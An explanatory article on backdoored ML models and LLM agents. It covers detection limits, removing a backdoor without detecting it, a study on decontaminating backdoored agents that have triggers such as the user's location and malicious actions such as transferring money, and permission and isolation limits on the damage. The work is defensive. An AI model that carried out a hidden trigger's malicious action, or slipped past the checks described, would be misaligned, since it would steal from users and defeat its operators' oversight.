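With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is about 1 − c·d·ε, and never falls below one half. Here c is a constant, and ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the class of models is, as the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, d·ε is 0.001. Although rare triggers are the hardest for a tester to find by chance, they are the easiest for this defender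 to recognise, because almost all the model's other answers are still reliable evidence of what it should do.

The result is less favourable when computing power is limited. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable class of models. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient detector can work on every network. The defender's guarantees also depend on the trigger being chosen at random. Someone who plants a backdoor in a shop's agent chooses the trigger, and Christiano and colleagues note that this would make an undetectable backdoor too easy to insert.

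### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The paper credits the comparison to Or Zamir.

One of their examples is a program that adds numbers and gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. The u cancels out, leaving x + y, but the program never receives x and y together as inputs. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets x + y wrong.

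Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for models whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to a function dominated by a few simple patterns in the input. Their methods need only the model's answers and assume nothing about how an attacker altered the model, but they do rely on the correct answers having this structure. The results don't extend to language agents, because nobody knows how to split a customer's question about an order into random questions whose answers combine into the right reply.

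The 2022 paper by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proposes another defence, which adds random noise to the input and averages the model's answers. This works only if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input, so it suits small changes to numbers better than triggers made of ordinary text.

### Does silence after retraining show that the backdoor is gone?

Defenders usually try to remove a backdoor from a language model by retraining it, but they can't target a trigger they don't know. A recent approach plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that the original backdoor disappears too. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this on agents built from Qwen3-8B, with triggers such as the user's location or language and malicious actions such as transferring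 money.

In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the first about 56% of the time. In other cases, the original attack survived fully or partly, or the old trigger activated the defender's action. Training the agent to ignore the second trigger then removed most of the surviving attacks. The original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 models when this training taught the agent to continue with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when it taught the agent to mention the trigger and refuse the malicious action.

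Agents with two to four backdoors were harder to clean. Planting another backdoor erased only 28 of 78 original backdoors (36%). Training the agent to ignore that new trigger brought 19 of 21 originals below 5%. In a separate test, the researchers trained agents to ignore one of the attacker's own triggers, which a real defender wouldn't know. This cleared 52 of the 60 other backdoors.

These results are promising for a defence that doesn't require the original trigger, but they come from one model and one set of test tasks. The backdoors may also have been unusually easy to overwrite. Huang and colleagues trained the agents to write a fixed phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", when they recognised a trigger, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. When the old and new triggers were of the same type, the original attack never remained fully effective after the second backdoor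 was planted. The researchers attribute this to the shared phrase, which a real attacker would have no reason to include.

The researchers could also test the result of retraining because they knew the original trigger. An operator who doesn't know the trigger sees the agent behave well both before and after retraining, so good behavior afterwards is no evidence that retraining worked. Even an attack success rate below 5% could mean dozens of thefts if the trigger appears in 1,000 sessions.

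An agent may still recognise a trigger after it has stopped attacking. Three models that Huang and colleagues trained to refuse the second backdoor's action still recognised its trigger every time. The researchers also found traces of the original backdoor in the intermediate-layer activations of one decontaminated agent, although it behaved normally.

These traces are weaker evidence that the backdoor remains. Before decontamination, similar traces were prominent even on an input without the trigger, so they don't show that the agent still distinguishes triggered inputs from ordinary ones. The researchers had also calibrated their method on text from the backdoor and decontamination training, which may have made backdoor-related words more likely to appear. A more direct test of whether the traces matter would be to check if further harmless training brings the attack back.

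Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that every neural network has an equivalent, slightly larger version that gradient descent, the standard training method, doesn't change. Any backdoor in that version would survive further training, but a developer would probably notice that the model couldn't learn anything new.

### Limiting the damage

An operator with an inconclusive result can reduce the harm a backdoor could do by limiting the agent's permissions. In one example from the Microsoft research, a change of date leads the agent to download and run an attacker's code with whatever permissions the agent already has. As Matsuoka notes, an agent without permission to delete protected data can't delete it by itself, whatever is hidden in its weights. If the shop agent's tools return only the current customer's record, the 7 attacks the detector misses each day expose at most 7 customers.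 An agent that can read the whole database could expose every customer in a single session.

According to Help Net Security, Microsoft also advises running agent-written code in an isolated environment and restricting outgoing network traffic. The shop could allow connections only to its courier and its payment provider, which would block the theft even if no detector recognised it. A model that runs locally without network access can't send data out. The operator has to enforce these limits outside the agent, where the agent can't change them.

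Isolation also matters between agents. Matsuoka gives a constructed example with two groups of agents that can pass malicious instructions to each other. Neither group could sustain the spread alone, but when the two interact, the number of compromised agents grows by about 9% per round. With external isolation and limits on what agents can store, that number shrinks by about 62% per round. Backups need protection too, because an agent that can alter them could destroy the clean copies or restore a compromised copy.

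Microsoft recommends human approval for actions that could do serious harm, such as running commands or changing permissions. Human review has the same problem with false alarms as any other detector, so reviewers are likely to be more careful if the agent rarely asks for approval. They also need to see the customer's request, because the shop agent's theft can look like routine logging if they see only the tool call.
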